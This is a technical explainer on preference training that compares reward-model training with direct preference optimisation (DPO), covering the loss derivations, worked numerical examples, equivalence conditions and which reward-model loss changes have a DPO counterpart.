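# Whether reward-model improvements carry over to direct preference optimisation and other ranking-based alignment methods

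## Training on preference comparisons, with and without a reward model

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers. The training data consist of comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer.

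Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. The older way is to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, leaves out the reward model and applies almost the same loss (the quantity that training minimises) to the language model itself. Researchers have found many ways to improve reward models, such as changing the loss or cleaning the labels. Because the two losses are so similar, at least some of these improvements should help DPO too. Algebra can partly show which ones do, but experiments are needed for the rest.

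### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). OpenAI collected such pairs from about 40 contractors when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the labels in any such dataset are therefore mistakes or honest differences of taste, which limits how well any model can predict them.

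To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. A separate model of this kind is an explicit reward model. The link between its scores and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. In this model the probability that a person prefers one answer is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

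$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward difference. When the difference is zero, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's, and grows roughly linearly when the model scores the rejected answer much higher. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart even after the order is right. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero.

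In the second half of the pipeline the language model in training, the policy $\pi$, writes answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. The aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and the coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble its training data, and a policy that produces very different answers can earn high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

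Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this step, needs a lot of compute and is fiddly to use. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO must keep four models in memory at once, while DPO needs only two. The pipeline does work, though. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

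### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this same objective and solve it on paper. For a given reward function, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns maximising it into minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the solution is $\pi^*$.

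As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the DPO loss:

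$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The direct preference optimisation loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. An answer's implicit reward, $\hat r(y)$, is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of that answer to the reference policy's.

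Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution does not limit which reward functions can be represented. Provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability, every reward function matches the implicit reward of exactly one policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The theorem shows that this policy exists, but whether DPO and the two-stage pipeline reach the same policy from a finite set of pairs depends on further conditions.

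Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{reward difference})$, so that pairs the model ranks in the wrong order count most. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight, and on summarisation it produced strings of the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

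### One pair in numbers

In this example, the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. Its total log-probability is lower because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. The figures are invented, and beta is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −120 | −95 |
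| Log-probability under the policy | −116 | −96 |
| Log of the ratio | +4 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (beta = 0.1) | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The reward difference is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a preference probability of 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference policy were the same model, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was 0.693. An explicit reward model that scored the two answers 2.1 and 1.6 would have the same loss of 0.474.

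Beta sets the scale for converting log-probabilities into rewards. At 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-probabilities give a reward difference of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, and the pair has nearly stopped contributing to training. An explicit reward model has no such factor linking its scores to any language model's probabilities.

The implicit reward can rank two answers correctly while the policy remains more likely to produce the rejected one. In the example, the policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher, which makes it about 485 million times likelier than the chosen one. If the policy's log-probabilities were instead −130 for the chosen answer and −110 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be −10 and −15. The reward difference would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same, although the chosen answer would be about 22,000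 times less likely than before training. A uniform drop in scores is harmless in a reward model, but a policy's probabilities sum to one, so the probability that both answers lose goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

### Two routes for an improvement

An improvement in reward modelling can reach the policy in two quite different ways, and the phrase "carry over" covers both.

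One way a reward-model improvement can carry over to DPO is through the loss. Suppose reward models rank better with a target margin, an amount $m$ by which the reward difference should exceed zero, so that the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\text{reward difference} - m)$. Putting the implicit reward into that formula gives a new version of DPO, without a separate reward model. For the pair above, a target margin of 1 would raise the loss from 0.474 to 0.974 and strengthen the training update, even though the pair is already ranked correctly. The same substitution works for any loss that takes rewards as its input, including losses that drop the logistic function or score more than two answers at a time. Many direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference data without reinforcement learning against a reward model, have this form. The substitution is always easy to write down, but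 its effect is harder to predict because the policy now both scores and writes the answers.

The other route is through the training data. The policy's loss stays the same, but a better explicit reward model labels or scores the answers the policy trains on. In the setup Xiao and colleagues describe, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a trained reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the best one or on the resulting ranking. Preference pairs made this way are called on-policy because their answers come from the policy itself or from its starting model.

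Rafailov and colleagues' first experiment already used this setup. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and drew six preference pairs from each set of four. In that experiment, the classifier's scores were the correct standard by definition. An ordinary reward model only approximates human judgement, so improving it might help.

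Some reward-model improvements can reach DPO only through the data the reward model labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models under controlled conditions and found that much of their performance depended on the base model. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama 3.1. Changing the loss can't give that advantage to a policy trained from a different base model, but the better reward model can still label the policy's data. So evidence about whether an improvement works in the loss is weak evidence about whether it works through labelling, and vice versa. For example, adding a target margin to the DPO loss might do nothing, while a reward model trained with the same margin might pick better preference pairs for DPO.

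### Ranking accuracy and policy quality

Preference training, with or without an explicit reward model, can look like a success or a failure depending on the measure. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Policy quality is how good the trained policy's own answers are, as rated by people, a judge model or a correctness check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Both measures apply to a DPO-trained policy, but only ranking accuracy applies to an explicit reward model, because it doesn't generate answers.

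*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of ranking accuracy. It has 2,985 prompts across chat, safety and reasoning, each with a verified better answer and a worse one, so random guessing scores 50%. It can score implicit and explicit rewards on the same scale, provided the reference policy is available. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues), uses one correct answer and three wrong ones in most categories, so random guessing scores 25% there. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

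Best-of-n sampling lies between the two kinds of measurement. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The quality of the selected answers shows how useful the scores are, without training the policy further.

For policy quality, three benchmarks recur in this literature, and all of them use a strong language model as judge.

- AlpacaEval has the judge compare a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In the length-controlled version, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.
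- Arena-Hard also measures wins against a baseline, on 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 real queries to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models.
- MT-Bench has the judge grade answers in conversations of more than one turn. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced it, strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

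These benchmarks differ in how small a difference they can detect. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with confidence and MT-Bench only 22.6%, so a tie on MT-Bench is poor evidence that two training methods are equally good. Response length is also known to distort win rates. Dubois and colleagues raised one GPT-4 model's plain AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detail instead of brevity. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

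The judge's prompt also affects the result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked for concision. A gap of a few points between two losses could therefore come from the wording of the judge's prompt.

Ranking accuracy correlates with policy quality in best-of-n sampling, but less closely in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60.3, the score of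 a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data as their reward models. A gap of nearly 19 points in ranking accuracy therefore made little difference. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on a different kind of prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, a higher score went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

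## When direct preference optimisation and reward-model training have the same solution

A developer with a set of preference pairs can fit a reward model to them and run reinforcement learning against it until the policy stops improving, or can run DPO on the same pairs. If both procedures end at the same policy, a better loss for the reward model is also a better loss for DPO. Four conditions together guarantee this, and also guarantee that the shared policy is the best one for people's actual preferences:

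- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so some true reward function generates the labels.
- The reward model can represent that true reward, and the language model can represent the optimal policy for it.
- The pairs cover the possible answers well enough to fix their relative rewards.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss, with enough labels that their frequencies match the true probabilities.

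Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove this result and a second one under weaker assumptions. Both procedures minimise the same loss, each over its own set of reward functions. The reward model can learn any function its network can compute, while DPO can learn only the implicit rewards of policies that the language model can express. If the two sets match, up to a constant for each prompt, the two minima match as well. Reinforcement learning turns the learned reward into a policy through the exponential formula, and a DPO policy already satisfies that formula for its own implicit reward. The final policies are therefore identical, even when no function in the set equals the true reward. Shi and colleagues credit Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, with proving this first.

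So some of the four conditions keep the two procedures together, and others only keep them right.

### Circular preferences and missing comparisons

The Bradley-Terry condition is of the second sort. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these circular preferences. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so reinforcement learning and DPO both leave the reference policy unchanged and are wrong in the same way.

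The two methods can have different solutions when the dataset lacks some comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. With beta set to 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. If the dataset compares only A with B, the DPO loss determines only the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that gives A 2.7%, B 1.0% and C 96.3% therefore has practically the same loss as the optimal one.

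The reward model's loss doesn't constrain C's score either, but the model still scores C based on its resemblance to other text. Reinforcement learning samples C and uses that score to update the policy. Ordinary DPO never samples C, so C's probability changes only as a side effect of the updates for A and B. Both outcomes depend on how the network generalises, which the shared loss does not determine.

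### Whether the reference policy matters

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO pursues the same objective as the two-stage pipeline only if the reference policy is also good enough to begin with. They call this pipeline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Write $\delta$ for a policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus its log-probability of the rejected one, so that a positive $\delta$ means the policy favours the chosen answer. For a true reward difference $\Delta r$, the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective satisfies

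$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, a true reward difference of 1 and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -15$, the optimum is $\delta^* = -15 + 10 = -5$. Even if reinforcement learning reaches this optimum exactly, the policy still favours the rejected answer, because the penalty for leaving the reference policy outweighs the reward. DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent, according to Yang and colleagues' theorem, if and only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data.

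We can test that with the example. A true reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the chosen answer 73% of the time, so if many people label the pair, 73% of the labels favour that answer and 27% favour the other. Most preference datasets instead have only one label per pair, from one person. The table gives the DPO loss in both cases as training raises $\delta$ from its starting value.

| $\delta$ | Implicit reward difference | Loss with 73% of labels for the chosen answer | Loss with one label |
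|---|---|---|---|
| −15 (reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.605 | 0.201 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.030 |

With the true label frequencies, the loss is lowest where the logistic function of the implicit reward difference equals 0.73. This happens at $\delta = -5$, exactly the reinforcement-learning optimum, even though this pair violates Yang and colleagues' condition. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as $\delta$ grows, so no finite $\delta$ minimises it.

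The theorem goes wrong because the two halves of its proof use different labels. In the "if" half, the labels follow the true probabilities, and the reinforcement-learning optimum minimises the DPO loss whether or not $\delta^*$ is positive. In the "only if" half, every label favours the chosen answer, and Yang and colleagues show that a policy can lower the DPO loss by moving beyond the reinforcement-learning optimum. But this is also true when the reference policy already favours the chosen answer. An explicit reward model trained on one label per pair has the same problem. With such labels, the result of either procedure depends on when training stops and on how much the network has to share between pairs.

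Two of the paper's claims still hold. The optimal policy favours the chosen answer only if $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is above $-\Delta r/\beta$, and a falling DPO loss is not evidence that the policy has reached that point. Both claims also apply to the two-stage pipeline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the pipeline's result the correct trade-off for its stated objective.

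It is harder to say how often this happens. Yang and colleagues count violations in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The average reward difference divided by beta is only 0.20 in their data, so the average reward difference is 0.02. If the rewards were on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would choose the better answer 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably on some other scale. In that case, the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs in which the reference policy gives the chosen answer the lower probability, as it often does when the chosen answer is longer.

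Their experiments do suggest that DPO does worse from a bad starting point. They fine-tuned the same model on the rejected answers from 20% of the data and then ran DPO from there, which gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 17.2%. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a target margin that grows as the reference policy's probabilities shrink, and it reached 27.6% from the same start. They did not run reinforcement learning in this comparison, and by the formula above it would have been affected by the same bad reference policy. Another result counts against their explanation. Replacing every negative $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with zero removes the supposed cause, yet from the ordinary starting model this version scored 23.9% and CPO scored 34.0%, so CPO's advantage seems to come mostly from something else.

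### A policy that cannot express the optimum

The condition on what the models can represent is a more serious obstacle. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem covers every possible assignment of probabilities to answers, whereas a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then settles for the closest implicit reward the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. (An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give.)

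Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore lowers the second's, and the third's always lies between them. All three answers start out equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and the policy can match that rate only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best answer less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, DPO lowers $\theta$ and the best answer becomes more likely. The labels are accurate and plentiful in both cases. The table shows the calculations with beta set to 1.

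| | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |
| Either method with an unrestricted policy | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 2.58 |

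In the second row, DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training. A reward model with a free score for each answer would learn 2, 3 and 1 (up to a constant) from either dataset, provided that the comparisons connect all three answers. Reinforcement learning would then find the best policy that the single parameter allows. DPO reverses the order once comparisons of the first answer with the third are only about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, if those two are equally common.

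According to Gopalan and colleagues, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO needs good coverage, meaning a reference policy that gives reasonable probability to every answer a trained policy might favour. In this example, DPO fails even though the reference policy has the best possible coverage, giving each answer a probability of one third, so good coverage is not sufficient when the policy is restricted.

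Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free variable to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty confines these variables to reward changes that would not alter the reinforcement-learning solution near the reference policy. In the example, the variables can add 2.5 to the first two answers and 1 to the third. The policy then only has to supply −0.5 for the first answer and +0.5 for the second, which it can do exactly, however many times each pair was compared. The proof holds when beta is large and the policy stays close to its reference, which may not be true of training at a beta of 0.1.

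AuxDPO outperformed DPO when each was used to train Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 25.4% before preference training to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The comparison included two other direct alignment methods but no policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the two-stage solution. AuxDPO's extra variables might also help by absorbing mistaken labels.

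### Limits on the reward model

A reward model can also be too weak. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues work out whether direct preference optimisation or reward-model training gives the better policy, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
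|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win; equal if both have the same limits |

In one construction, either DPO or reinforcement learning can be strictly better, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is limited. Two answers are equally good and a third is worse, but the limited model has to give the third a reward, explicit or implicit, exactly halfway between the other two. If the policy is limited, the tied comparisons lead DPO to give the first two answers equal implicit rewards. The third then gets the same reward, so the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards can do better by favouring one of the good answers over the other, which also makes the bad one less likely. If the reward model is limited instead, it gives all three answers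 the same score and reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum.

Shi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on a safety dataset, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. These runs used online DPO, which collects new comparisons on answers from the current policy. When both models have matching limits, new comparisons can make DPO outperform the two-stage pipeline, but Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which new comparisons do not help a policy that cannot express the optimum.

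They think the policy is more likely to be the weak one, because it has more to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a policy has to choose the first token according to what the reference policy would probably write after it and how good the full answer would be. Even if the true reward depends only on whether a certain word appears, the policy has to learn which openings tend to lead to that word.

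### Limited data

The same difference affects how many preference pairs each method needs. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token answers whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. With $n$ pairs, a reward model restricted to a few features can achieve a squared error of the order of $k \log d / n$. DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy's probabilities and so no longer depends on only a few features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these errors are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors.

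This is an argument about what is possible, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't impose such a restriction. Finding the best small set of features also takes a lot of computation. For an estimator that needs less, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of the order of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks more slowly than $d/n$ and so guarantees no advantage once data are plentiful. In their experiments, with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and the same GPT-2 starting model, the reward model learned more from small datasets than DPO did, which is the direction they predicted.

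According to Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues had already proposed the general idea. If good answers are easier to recognise than to write, first learning a simple reward model narrows the search for a policy.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reached a less one-sided result, which Shi and colleagues also summarise. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features and a dataset of $n$ preference pairs, the statistical error is of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the two-stage pipeline and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's term is larger on small datasets but shrinks faster as $n$ grows. At a beta of 0.1, ignoring constants, it is the smaller term when there are more than 100 pairs per feature. These are upper bounds, so they don't establish which method makes the smaller error. The two analyses agree that a small dataset favours the reward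 model.

### Consequences for a reward-model improvement

The proof that direct preference optimisation and reward-model training reach the same policy when their models match does not rely on the logistic function, and it holds for any loss that depends only on reward differences. If both methods use the same preference pairs and the same limits on their models, replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a better loss of this kind therefore improves both policies equally. In practice, the models match only approximately. Even a reward model built from the same starting model as the policy has a different output layer and generalises differently.

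The effects of changing the data are less predictable. Removing easy pairs or oversampling difficult ones changes how often each kind of comparison occurs. A flexible reward model with plenty of labels learns the same rewards regardless, but a restricted policy trained with DPO can learn to rank responses differently. A pair-selection method that makes no difference to reward models could therefore still help or harm DPO.

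Three kinds of reward-model improvement can reach DPO only through the pairs that the reward model labels: gains from a stronger base model, gains from exploiting the simplicity of the true reward, and better scores on answers missing from the existing pairs. Having only one label per pair is a problem for both DPO and reward-model training because reward differences can then grow without limit, so a change that prevents this has a good chance of helping both.

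Which answers the reward model improves on also matters. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for a policy flexible enough to follow the reward model, the final policy is affected by errors in the size of reward differences between answers it would write. Bradley-Terry training uses whatever pairs are in the dataset, and it is much less sensitive to errors on pairs with very different rewards. At a reward difference of 4, a small error has about a fourteenth of the effect on the gradient that it has at zero. A reward model can therefore rank held-out pairs more accurately without getting any better on the answers that determine the final policy.

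## Which changes to reward-model training have a counterpart in DPO

The equivalence between DPO and reward-model training covers any loss that depends only on reward differences. A proposed reward-model loss can be tested by adding the same number to the rewards of both answers to a prompt. If the loss doesn't change, it has a DPO version, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is also added to both rewards and cancels. If the loss changes, substituting DPO's expression for the reward leaves a term that nobody can compute.

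*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares five reward-model losses, only some of which pass this test. The table shows each loss for a pair with rewards of 2.1 and 1.6, before and after adding 10 to both.

| Loss | Formula | Rewards 2.1 and 1.6 | Rewards 12.1 and 11.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
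| Hinge, with $m = 1$ | $\max(0,\; m - (r_w - r_l))$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalised | $-\log\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/\sqrt{r_w^2 + r_l^2}\big)$ | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Separate logistic terms | Bradley-Terry $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$ | 2.37 | 12.07 |
| Zero-centred, with $\lambda = 0.001$ | Bradley-Terry $+\,\lambda\,(\text{average reward})^2$ | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The Bradley-Terry and hinge losses have direct counterparts in DPO. The other three losses depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, so they need more work before they can apply to a policy.

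A loss that compares rewards across prompts needs more care, because the constant depends on the prompt. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase. The constant cancels if the paraphrase rewords only the answer, since both scores share a prompt. If the paraphrase also rewords the prompt, the constants are $\beta\log Z(x)$ and $\beta\log Z(x')$, which generally differ.

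Passing the test is also not always enough, because some losses use other quantities from inside the reward model, such as its hidden states (the vectors the network computes at each token). A policy has hidden states too, but they serve a different purpose.

### Changes to the pair, the model and the data

It helps to sort reward-model improvements by what they change.

| What changes | Examples | Counterpart in DPO |
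|---|---|---|
| The target or weight of each pair | Target margins, label smoothing, pair weights | Usually the same formula with the implicit reward |
| The score layer or hidden states | Regularisation, ensembles, weight averaging, zero-centred rewards | A new construction, often with a different effect |
| The training data | Corrected labels, filtered pairs, added pairs | The same pairs, used directly |

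Data changes are the easiest to carry over, though they may affect a restricted policy differently, for the reasons given in the previous section. They can also reach DPO indirectly, through a reward model used to produce its training data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for answers a reward model scores wrongly and retrains the reward model on them. Policies trained by DPO on data from the repaired reward model wrote answers of about the same quality as before, or slightly better.

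Changes to the score layer are the hardest to carry over, because DPO has no such layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the usual single score with a sparse sum of non-negative factors. This change cut the correlation between reward and answer length from 0.488 to 0.123 on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs with subtle differences. DPO trains a language model, whose output layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, so there is no single reward to split into factors.

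### Zero-centred rewards

Hong and colleagues propose the zero-centred loss, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. It adds a penalty equal to the square of the average reward over all the answers in a batch. They trace poor generalisation in reward models to the lengths of the hidden states. The score layer's weights hardly grow during training, so the network increases reward differences mainly by pushing hidden states apart, and their lengths vary more as a result.

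In their main experiment, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences. They trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 examples and tested them on new prompts, on answers from unfamiliar language models, and on both at once. The zero-centred loss agreed best with ArmoRM in every test. The loss with separate logistic terms did worse than plain Bradley-Terry, as they had predicted, because it pushes rewards apart more strongly.

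The benefit was less even with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On RM-Bench, a penalty weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at about 70%. The gain may be worth the loss, because according to Hong and colleagues, earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs, but not on easy ones, predicts policy quality. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using a penalty weight of 0.001. It had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the plain reward model, and its answers were 39% shorter. The 0.6-point gap on 805 instructions could be chance, but the difference in length is too large to be.

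Other groups have found less benefit. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) added the same penalty to a 2-billion-parameter reward model, which averaged 72.23% on RewardBench with the penalty and 72.25% without it. *BaseReward* (2025) tests a similar penalty on reward models for images and text but omits it from the default training recipe.

It is also uncertain why the penalty works. Hong and colleagues define it as the square of the average reward in a batch, so its gradient pushes every reward by the same amount, and a batch with rewards of +50 and −50 would incur no penalty. But the gradient they give is that of the average squared reward, which pulls each reward towards zero in proportion to its size and so shrinks extreme rewards most. RLOO, the reinforcement-learning method in their experiments, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers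 to the same prompt, so shifting all rewards equally can't directly affect the policy. Any benefit must come from a change in how the reward model ranks or spaces the answers.

In DPO, the same penalty would have a quite different effect: it would discourage training from making both answers less likely, which plain DPO permits. In the first section's worked example, implicit rewards of +0.4 and −0.1 gave the same DPO loss as −1.0 and −1.5, but the square of the average is 0.02 for the first pair and 1.56 for the second, where both answers have become less likely.

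It would also hold the policy back. If the reference policy wrote the answers, the expected implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This average is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy, so a policy trained on such answers can centre its scores on average only by remaining unchanged. A reward model can centre its scores by shifting them all by the same amount, which doesn't affect how it ranks answers. Hong and colleagues tested the penalty only on explicit reward models.

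### Hidden-state regularisation and ensembles

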